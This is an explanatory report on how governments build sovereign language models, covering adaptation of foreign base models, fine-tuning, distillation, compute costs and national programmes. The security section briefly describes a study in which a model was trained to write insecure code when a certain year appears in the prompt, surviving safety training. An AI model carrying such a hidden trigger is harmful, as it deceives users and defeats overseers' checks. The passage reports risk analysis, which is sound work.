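One of those four models was a 7B model that the Saudi team trained from scratch, and it scored better than the 7B model adapted from Llama 2. But it was trained on 5.2 trillion tokens, compared with 3.2 trillion for the adapted model (including Llama 2's own training), and the team used over four times as much compute to train it. So the result is weak evidence that starting from scratch is better in itself.

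Adaptation works better when the base model is larger. On SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own test suite, the 120B version of SEA-LION v4.8 averaged 63.4, up from 49.3 for the Nemotron model it was built on. Its Tamil score rose from 22 to 56 and its Burmese score from 5 to 31. The 30B version gained much less. Its Burmese score rose from 3 to 11, and its Thai score fell slightly below its base model's.

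### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After continued pre-training, the model knows more of the language but may be worse at following instructions. Builders correct this by fine-tuning the model on pairs of instructions and good answers. Ng and colleagues used about 9.5 million pairs, mainly in English and about reasoning, mathematics and code, then another 7.3 million that were mostly in Southeast Asian languages. They also merged their model's weights with those of other models built from the same base, to recover abilities that training had weakened.

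The last step is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to the same problem. The program gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the algorithm computes

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison. The problems therefore have to be ones the model solves only some of the time.

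### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation is another way to get training material. In its simplest form, a strong "teacher" model writes answers and the builder fine-tunes a weaker "student" on them. Ng and colleagues obtained 5 million of their instruction pairs this way, using larger Gemma and Qwen models as teachers. Distillation can work better than having the student practise on its own through reinforcement learning. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) notes that distilling DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, into Qwen 2.5 gave better results than applying reinforcement learning to Qwen 2.5 directly.

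SEA-LION v4.8 used a more demanding version called on-policy distillation. The student writes the answer, and the teacher, Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, gives its own probabilities for what should come next at each point. Training then reduces the difference between the two, which the team measured as

Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)],

where x is a possible next token, p(x) is the student's probability for it and q(x) is the teacher's. The sum is large when the student favours tokens that the teacher thinks unlikely. An advantage of this method is that the teacher corrects mistakes the student really makes, whereas a fixed set of model answers may never show them. But it requires the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. With an open-weight teacher the builder can compute them, while companies that sell access to closed models usually reveal few or none.

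Closed developers also object to distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, and in January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had done this. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026), both companies have since lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation.

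Terms of use that forbid training on a model's outputs are hard to enforce because they bind only the customer who accepted them. If that customer publishes the outputs as a dataset, somebody in another country can train on it without ever opening an account. A state can avoid a dispute over terms by using an open-weight model whose licence allows training on its outputs.

### How MBZUAI built the first K2 Think

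The first K2 Think was a reasoning model with no language-adaptation stage. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025, *K2-Think*) built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. They chose that model because it was small enough for quick experiments and Alibaba had not yet tuned it for reasoning, so any gain in reasoning would come from their own work.

Researchers at MBZUAI first fine-tuned the model on AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a public set of long worked solutions written by another model. Most of the improvement came in the first third of this training. They then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train it on nearly 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. These came from Guru, a dataset MBZUAI's own researchers had assembled.

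In the final system, a second language model wrote a short plan for each question, K2 Think produced three answers, and another model compared them in pairs and kept the best. Cerebras hardware ran the system at about 2,000 tokens per second, so a 32,000-token answer took 16 seconds.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 79.3% | 72.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 86.3% | 77.7% |
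| With planning and best of three | 90.8% | 81.2% |

AIME is an American mathematics competition. This test uses 30 questions from each year's edition, so a gain of seven points is about two more correct answers. Outside researchers have disputed K2 Think's published scores, which show that most of the improvement came from imitating another model's solutions, before MBZUAI's reinforcement learning began. When Cheng and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning directly to Qwen, its AIME 2024 score rose by nearly 40 percent, compared with 5 percent for the fine-tuned model, but Qwen still finished well below the fine-tuned model.

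Qwen supplied the architecture, the tokenizer and the general knowledge, along with nearly all the compute. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion tokens of pre-training. If the 32B model saw all of them, its training compute was

6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or nearly as much as Falcon-180B's.

MBZUAI did a tiny share of the computation. Suppose the model generated 16 answers of 20,000 tokens to each of the 92,000 problems, or 29 billion tokens. At 2N operations to generate each token and 6N to train on it, one pass through the problems would need about 7.5 × 10²¹ operations, 0.2 percent of Qwen's pre-training. The 16 answers are an assumption, but ten times as much computation would be only about 2 percent. Fine-tuning would have to process 180 billion tokens to reach 1 percent.

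### Which models governments build on

The January 2026 edition of the CNAS index lists 36 uses of a base model across the 23 projects, because some projects used more than one. Meta's Llama accounts for 14 of them, Mistral's models for 7, Gemma for 6, Qwen for 5 and OpenAI's Whisper for 3. American models make up nearly two-thirds of the uses, or about 61 percent without Whisper, which is a speech-recognition model.

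In the mid-2026 edition, three-fifths of the foreign base models are American. CNAS still ranks Llama first, with Mistral and Gemma tied for second. The numbers are small and rounded, so the two editions do not show that the American share is falling.

*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* found only one Qwen-based project before 2025, SEA-LION, and then one more in each quarter of that year. No new projects used Mistral after February 2025. By mid-2026, Chinese models were in use in six countries, five of which used Qwen. The sixth, Kazakhstan, built its national model with direct help from the Chinese company 01.AI, reportedly on a proprietary base model that others cannot download.

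The wider market has moved further towards Chinese models. The Tony Blair Institute reported in February 2026 that they made up 50 to 60 percent of recent open-model adoption, compared with 25 to 30 percent for American models. The CNAS figures differ partly because the index includes every project since 2023, and Llama had few rivals early in that period.

### What a builder inherits

Adapted models generally carry the licence of their base model. Baseten, a company that hosts models, notes that each version of Llama has its own custom licence. Ng and colleagues released both SEA-LION v3 models under the MIT licence, which has almost no conditions. But Meta and Google had attached conditions to the base models that AI Singapore could not waive, so a company that relies on the MIT label could break those conditions unknowingly.

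Gaps in a model's knowledge are harder to see in advance, because most suppliers do not publish their training data. Training the model on more text only partly fills them. On SEA-HELM's test of Burmese culture, where zero means no better than guessing, Nemotron 3 Nano scored zero, and so did the 30B SEA-LION v4.8 built on it. The 120B version of SEA-LION v4.8 scored 38, up from zero for its base model.

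An open model can pick up political slant from its pre-training text or its post-training. China's 2023 rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and many Chinese chatbots refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. A builder that starts from the raw base model, as MBZUAI did, avoids some of this, because developers usually teach refusals in post-training. Refusals are also fairly easy to remove. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions. A slant in what the model presents as ordinary fact would be harder to find than a refusal, and a builder that uses a foreign model to write its training data may reintroduce the slant.

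Security is the least certain part of building on another country's model. Cheng and colleagues tested K2 Think with 100 cases on each of several safety benchmarks, where 1 is the safest score. It did well at refusing toxic requests, but scored 0.47 on refusing to help with cyberattacks and 0.35 on keeping its hidden instructions secret. These weaknesses can't be attributed to Qwen, since MBZUAI's own training may have caused them or failed to add protection.

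A deliberately planted flaw would be more serious. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model could be trained to write insecure code whenever the prompt stated a certain year, and that standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A state that adapts a foreign base model would struggle to rule out a similar flaw, although the experiment is not evidence that any published base model contains one.

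### When suppliers publish less

In early 2026 the two most important suppliers both seemed to be closing their models. Meta launched Muse Spark, the successor to Llama, as a proprietary model in April. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said after internal safety reviews that it was not suitable for open release in its current form. Alibaba had withheld the weights of its largest model, Qwen3-Max, in September 2025. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) describes three more closed releases from Alibaba within three days the following spring, and a promise to keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes".

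Meta has since changed its approach. In August 2026 it published a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is more permissive than Llama's. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that in October Meta released the weights of a version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. But Meta had announced two stronger closed models three days earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026).

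Alibaba has been inconsistent about opening its models. It published the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 in February 2026, and in August it promised to release the weights of its new flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, within a week (Global Times' *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*). In November it kept the next flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed and said smaller versions would follow (The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*). The first of the smaller versions, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out on 4 December under Apache 2.0 (IT之家's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型*).

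The supply of open models has continued, but both companies now keep their best models for paying customers. This matters less to the many developers who adapt open models but could not retrain a flagship anyway. At the 20 bytes per parameter that TII needed for Falcon, fully retraining the open Muse Spark would require about 16 terabytes of chip memory, or 116 H200s, not counting memory for the text being processed. Qwen4-35B-A3B would need only five H200s. Lighter methods that train a small add-on and leave the base model's weights unchanged reduce both figures considerably.

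If a supplier stopped publishing models, its existing ones would still work but would gradually fall behind. The builder could then switch suppliers, as AI Singapore has done repeatedly. Its SEA-LION v3 used Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. The next version used Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, according to *OpenSeal* (2026), and v4.8 uses Nemotron. AI Singapore can reuse its instruction data and tests each time, but it has to repeat the continued pre-training. This took under 10,000 chip-hours for the latest models, which almost any state could afford.

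Switching only works while somebody is still publishing good bases. MBZUAI reduced its own exposure by rebuilding K2 Think on K2-V2.

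## Why a given capability gets cheaper to reach

Training a model of a given quality takes much less computation than it did a few years ago. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, after a training run of roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 146 in December 2025 with a fifth of that computation.

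Better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability, and newer chips provide more operations per dollar. Developers who did not make these advances can still benefit from many of them through published methods and code.

### Better algorithms and data

Researchers call the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance "algorithmic progress". Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that better data may account for most of it. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. If efficiency had improved tenfold every year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times more efficient, and the two designs are too similar to explain a gain that large. The training text changed much more, from raw web pages to filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks developers care about. TII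 saw something similar on a small scale with Falcon, where better data raised test scores and changes to the architecture did not.

Distillation can save even more compute. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 3 percent of the compute. That 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so a follower saves this much only if somebody else has already trained a stronger model.

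The algorithmic gains seem to come from very few ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the gains at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, to replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer. It attributes most of the rest to the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text.

These gains also grow with the size of the training run. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, although the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸. If the pattern holds, a university laboratory benefits less from such improvements than a large company does. States that train at around 10²⁴ FLOP, as the UAE has, should get most of the benefit.

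### Cheaper computation

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, when buyers began to switch to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips.

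A small state may gain less than the average suggests. Nvidia's older H100 gave only a quarter more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than in early 2023, so a buyer who could not get newer chips missed most of the improvement. The estimate also uses each chip's theoretical maximum speed and the price its main owner paid, which for Google's and Amazon's own chips is probably less than an outside customer would pay.

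### Published methods and code

Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017 and the Chinchilla study in 2022, and TII used both for Falcon at no cost. A state with a modest budget probably would not have produced either. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Adopting them is much cheaper because a follower can skip the ideas that failed.

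Published code also saves engineering time. TII wrote its own training framework, but a state that started from MBZUAI's would not have to. It would still need engineers to adapt the software to different hardware and handle failures during a training run.

The leading companies have become more secretive. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* notes that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods still spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. Chinese developers have also partly made up for the secrecy by publishing their designs. MBZUAI could base much of K2 Horizon on DeepSeek and Qwen designs because their developers had described them.

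### Why followers do not overtake leaders

Cheaper training helps the leaders too. Pilz, Heim and Brown combine algorithms and hardware in a simple model:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i)),

where i is the money spent on training compute, fₕ(i) is the number of operations it buys, and fₐ turns those operations into performance, p. An improvement in either function has two effects. The access effect is that a given performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, and this applies to the richest developers as well.

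Suppose a leader trains with 10²⁶ operations, a follower trains with 10²⁴, and algorithms improve sixfold in a year. Each developer now gets a result that would have taken six times as many operations a year earlier. The follower's new model is closer to the leader's old one, but the leader's new model still used 100 times as much compute. A developer with an even smaller budget reaches a given capability later, when the other two already have more capable models.

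In practice the leaders also increase their budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold.

The leaders' advantage shrinks when better performance stops being useful. Pilz, Heim and Brown give the example of reading handwritten digits, where software passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s. A leader can gain very little beyond that, so everyone else catches up. The same may be true of some government work, such as sorting letters or translating standard forms. A state could be years behind the frontier and still have a model good enough for those jobs.

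### How fast efficiency improves

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3× to 60× a year. How we assess the Falcon and K2 projects depends heavily on which estimate we use.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a fall of about 3× a year. Their 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly fall of between 5.3× and 1.8×. Epoch AI, using updated data, gives a much wider interval of 1.5× to 64× a year. The 2024 study covered only pre-training, and its data ended before reasoning models appeared, so its estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

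In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used newer models and arrived at about 6×. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

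exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimated rate of software improvement is very sensitive to k, which measures how much capability extra compute adds. If k is low, better software must have caused more of the improvement. Using Llama 2 data, k is 0.20 and the estimated rate is 4×. Using Llama 3.1 data, k is 0.12 and the rate is 20×. With statistical error included, the range is 1× to 50×, based on 12 Llama models.

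The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each of several capability levels, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median across the levels was 16× a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was nearly 60×. His best guess was 20×, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate lay between 2× and 200×.

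Part of the disagreement is over what to measure. Scher wanted to know how quickly other developers can match a capability after someone has demonstrated it, so he included distilled models, which Ho and colleagues left out of their main analysis in 2025. The 2024 study excluded post-training, whereas the scores in Scher's data reflect it. Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, because a follower can learn from the leader's outputs and already knows the goal is achievable.

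Scher's numbers are also noisy because only a few models determine each trend. The rate was about 30,000× a year at one capability level and 2× at another. A reader objected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44× while the median stayed at 16×, so the median is the safer of his two figures.

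Two other problems probably push his estimate up. Developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and reasoning models score higher by using more compute per answer. Scher compared Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later. The newer model scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies a rate of around 40× a year. But it also wrote many more tokens per answer, so a state that chose it would save on training and pay more to run it.

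Anson Ho estimates the overall rate at about 10×, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. Newer work has not narrowed the range much, and *The Closing Window* still cited estimates from 3× to 60× in August 2026.

### How long a smaller developer needs

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a developer needs 1/rᵗ of the original amount. A developer with one hundredth of the leader's compute has enough when rᵗ = 100, so

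t = ln 100 / ln r.

Efficiency gains alone would close a hundredfold gap in 4.2 years at 3× a year, 2.6 years at 6× and 1.7 years at 16×. But Epoch AI measured the best open-weight models at an average of only four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. To close a hundredfold gap in four months, efficiency would have to improve a millionfold a year, which is far above even the highest published estimates.

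The lag is shorter partly because the developers of the best open models are not that small. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about one and a half times as much as Falcon-180B used. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 11 times as much as for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

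A follower can also increase its own compute. If both developers' compute grows fivefold a year, as the frontier's has, the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of 5r and the formula becomes ln(gap) / ln(5r). The table gives the lag in years for both sizes of gap.

| Yearly efficiency gain | 1/100 of the compute, fixed | 1/100, growing 5× a year | 1/11 of the compute, fixed | 1/11, growing 5× a year |
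|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 16× | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Four months is about 0.3 years, so every figure in the table is too long. At 6×, a smaller gap and a growing budget reduce the lag from 2.6 years to about eight and a half months, which still leaves more than four months unexplained. The assumption of fivefold growth is also generous, since Epoch AI's estimates for the main Chinese open-weight models stayed between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP from May 2025 to January 2026.

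Copying, through distillation or by reproducing a leader's methods, probably accounts for much of the rest. The 16× and 60× rows already include some copying, because Scher counted distilled models. Tuning models to the tests could make the measured lag shorter than the real one, but it can't be the whole explanation if open models are also useful in practice. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue.

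The four-month lag therefore depends on companies that spend far less than the leaders but are still large businesses. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A state that downloads MiniMax's or Zhipu's models benefits from those companies' spending, but one that trains its own model with a hundredth of the leader's compute should expect to be one to three years behind. The shorter end of that range assumes that the state can learn from other developers' models.

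### What training-cost figures leave out

People who claim that frontier AI has become cheap usually quote the cost of a single training run. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported training cost of $5.6 million became famous in January 2025 as evidence that a company could rival the leaders for very little money. In its technical report, DeepSeek had calculated the figure from 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and said that it excluded earlier research and experiments.

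The figure is believable for the run it describes. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and saw 14.8 trillion tokens in pre-training, which gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Pre-training took 2.664 million of the chip-hours, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations per second. That is roughly a third of the H800's maximum at 16-bit precision, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format.

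The full cost of developing DeepSeek's model was certainly higher. The Saudi team behind ALLaM used four to five times as many chip-hours on the whole project as its four final pre-training runs should have needed. If DeepSeek's experiments and failed runs took a similar share, the compute bill would be between $22 million and $28 million. The ratio could easily differ for a team that tests many new ideas.

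Staff would add a comparable amount. A team of 100 people averaging $200,000 each would cost $20 million a year. Data is harder to price. DeepSeek used one of its own reasoning models to write some of V3's post-training examples, and the $5.6 million does not include the cost of developing that model.

The training cost of DeepSeek's V3 already includes part of the price of the hardware, because it counts rent of $2 an hour for each chip. At that rate, the rent would cover a chip's purchase price in about 19 months. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $57 million to buy at $28,000 each, Epoch AI's 2024 price for the similar H100. That excludes the servers and networking around them. Adding the full $57 million to the training cost would count part of the hardware cost twice. But the purchase does become a separate expense for a state that has to buy the chips and then leaves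 them idle after one run.

These omissions also make comparisons between developers unreliable. Pilz, Heim and Brown cite a report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million to train, about 18 times DeepSeek's figure for V3, but GPT-4's estimated training compute was only about six times V3's. Cheaper chips may explain part of the difference, but the two figures may also cover different expenses.

For a state planning a model of V3's size, $50 million for experiments, training and a year of salaries is a more realistic starting point than $5.6 million.

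## What other states have needed

The UAE built Falcon with chips rented from Amazon, public money from Abu Dhabi and some engineers from a French start-up. South Korea, Switzerland and India have since trained large models from scratch. They used broadly similar amounts of computation. Falcon-180B took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Switzerland's Apertus about 6.3 × 10²⁴, and A.X K2, SK Telecom's successor to A.X K1, about 1.7 × 10²⁴. The programmes differ more in where their chips and staff came from, and in whether anyone had agreed to use the model.

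### South Korea: a contest between companies

South Korea's science ministry launched its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project in June 2025 and made companies compete for public support. In August it chose five consortia, with LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom and Upstage as their leaders, to build large language models with "purely domestic technology", according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The target was 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry would test the models every six months and drop one team each time, until two remained in the first half of 2027.

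The Korea Times (2025) put the initial budget at about 200 billion won ($136 million) for chips, data and researchers. That is $27 million per team, close to the upper estimate for Falcon-180B's final training run. Inven Global reported that each team got 2.8 billion won for data, and that the five teams shared a further 30 billion won of purchased data and broadcast video. Data support therefore came to 44 billion won, about a fifth of the budget. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud received no chips in the first year because they were leasing chips to the project.

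By early 2026 the standard allocation was the equivalent of 768 Nvidia B200 chips per team, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif And Trillion Labs Apply For Additional Call For 'National AI' Project*. A B200 can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 30 percent of that rate, a team's chips would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in six months. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says the model has 33 billion active parameters and was trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, so six months of the allocation would be enough for nearly five such training runs. A.X K2 took slightly less compute than A.X K1, despite having a third more total parameters, because it was trained on less text.

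### What counts as "from scratch"

The first round, in January 2026, removed two teams instead of one. NC AI did not meet the performance standard. Naver Cloud met it but failed the independence requirement. This surprised many people because Naver Cloud had looked like the favourite.

Naver's model handled images and sound as well as text. Such a model needs encoders, smaller networks that turn a picture or recording into numbers the language model can process. Yoo explains in *Sovereign AI and the limits of autonomy* that Naver had used pretrained encoders with links to Chinese entities. The ministry said this conflicted with building a system from scratch.

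A language model can start from random weights and still depend on an encoder someone else trained, so whether the system was trained from scratch depends on which parts count. Using a published design is less of a problem, since the builder still has to train every weight. MBZUAI based parts of K2 Horizon on DeepSeek's designs, and India's Sarvam uses DeepSeek's attention method. A borrowed encoder brings the same risk as a borrowed base model, because its new owner can't easily check what it learned. But an encoder is a small part of the system, and Naver could presumably have trained a replacement. Yoo worries more broadly that if a company with Naver's data and infrastructure can fail this test, few developers anywhere could pass a strict version.

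The ministry then changed its rules and opened an extra place, which went to the start-up Motif Technologies. Motif developed its model from February to July, while the other teams worked from January to June.

### The second round and the change of plan

In August the ministry eliminated Motif, although its model scored highest on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability. Motif 3 scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that the ministry called Motif 3 the best model from outside the United States and China.

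The scoring rules explain the result. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert opinion for 35 and user tests for 25. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from the index and 15 from Korean government tests. Motif objected that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*), but a 16-point lead on a 100-point index is worth exactly four points when the index has a weight of 25. Motif had a better case when it asked whether the users knew whose model they were testing.

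SK Telecom finished narrowly ahead of Upstage, with 70.6 points to 69.9, according to 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*. The category averages in 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, add up to about 68.8 per team, or 275.4 for all four. That leaves 134.9 points for LG and Motif together. Since LG came third, Motif must have scored between 65 and 67.4, at most six points behind SK Telecom.

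By then the ministry doubted its plan. The target, 95 percent of the leading models' performance, rose whenever those models improved, and officials said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had widened the gap since April. The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026) reported in September that the ministry was reviewing whether to hold the final round. The ministry decided to continue and raised each remaining team's support to about 1,000 B200s. The third evaluation will choose two finalists in February 2027. LG made an interim model, K-EXAONE 2.5, free to use in November and aims to finish its entry by January.

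The ministry also proposed a separate frontier programme with a budget of 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), more than 20 times the contest's initial budget. The proposal allocates 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 chips of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation and 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data (서, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, 2026). Participating companies must match the government's investment with private money (Nam, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, 2026). On 2 December the National Assembly passed a 2027 budget that includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and training people (The Korea Times, *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year*, 2026).

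### Switzerland: a public supercomputer and strict data rules

Switzerland built Apertus with institutions it already had. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists a core team of 17 people, all at EPFL or ETH Zurich, the country's two federal technical universities. The third partner was CSCS, the national supercomputing centre. Its machine, Alps, has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips and serves science in general, including weather forecasting. The team therefore needed an allocation of time on Alps and did not have to buy or rent chips.

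Apertus has 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, both trained on about 15 trillion tokens. For the larger one,

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is two-thirds more than Falcon-180B. The GH200 is of the same generation as the H200s that SK Telecom used for A.X K1. At the speeds implied by that run, the 70B model would need 6 to 9 million chip-hours, or two to three months on the 4,096 chips that the team used at most. The time would be worth $12 million to $18 million at $2 an hour, the rent DeepSeek assumed for V3.

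The Apertus team also accepted legal limits that many developers ignore. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages to avoid. The team applied these opt-outs retroactively, so if a site had since excluded AI crawlers, the team also removed its pages from older copies of the web. It also filtered out personal data. To stop the model from memorising long passages, the team left a scattered selection of tokens out of the error calculation during training, so the model was never trained to predict a passage in full. Two of the project's advisers came from Vischer, a Swiss law firm. The team released the weights, data and code in September 2025.

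Public bodies can use Apertus with less worry about where its training text came from. The Italian-speaking Canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. The comparison would be fairer if Ticino had also fine-tuned Llama on the same documents. Confidentiality alone doesn't require a Swiss model, because a canton can run either model on its own servers.

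### India: discounted chips for start-ups

India's government paid for part of the chip time and left others to build the models. The IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of 103.72 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion), gave around 20 start-ups a 40 percent discount on chip time. The subsidy went to the cloud providers, not the start-ups, as Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar explained in Business Today's *Sarvam AI targets global inference players with Token Factory*. The mission allotted Sarvam 4,096 Nvidia H100s, the largest early award.

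Sarvam presented two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi on 18 February 2026 and released their weights on 6 March. Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open source models* reports that the smaller one was trained on 16 trillion tokens. The larger one uses about 10 billion parameters per token, so training it on the same amount of text would have taken about 10²⁴ FLOP, half as much as A.X K1.

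Sarvam devoted a large part of its training budget to a collection of text that it compiled itself in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, according to The Indian Express' *Sarvam releases open-weight models debuted at AI Summit* (2026). It also had technical help from Nvidia and used infrastructure from Yotta, an Indian data-centre company.

The government is to receive a 1 to 2 percent stake in Sarvam in return for the cheap chips, alongside a $300 million private funding round that values the company at $1.5 billion (Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*). At that valuation the stake is worth $15 million to $30 million, which roughly indicates the value of the support. Sarvam has since bought chips privately and uses them to run open-weight models for paying customers.

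The Delhi summit also featured Param2, a model with 17 billion parameters. BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, developed it. India therefore supported a venture-backed company and a university group at the same time, without making them compete for the same place.

### Kazakhstan and Japan

Kazakhstan bought expertise from China's 01.AI and got a national model, AlemLLM, without first building a team that could train one. If AlemLLM's base is proprietary, as reported, only 01.AI can supply the next version, so Kazakhstan is more dependent on that company than it would be on a model developer if it had adapted Llama or Qwen.

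Japan has more money and industry behind its project, but its main computing site does not exist yet. Noetra, a consortium led by SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips to train models for robots and factories. TechSpot's *Japan's first national AI factory will use 27,500 GPUs* puts initial public funding at ¥387.3 billion ($2.4 billion), which could rise to ¥1 trillion over five years, subject to annual reviews. At an estimated $5 million to $7 million per 72-chip rack, the racks alone would cost $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion and could use up all the initial funding.

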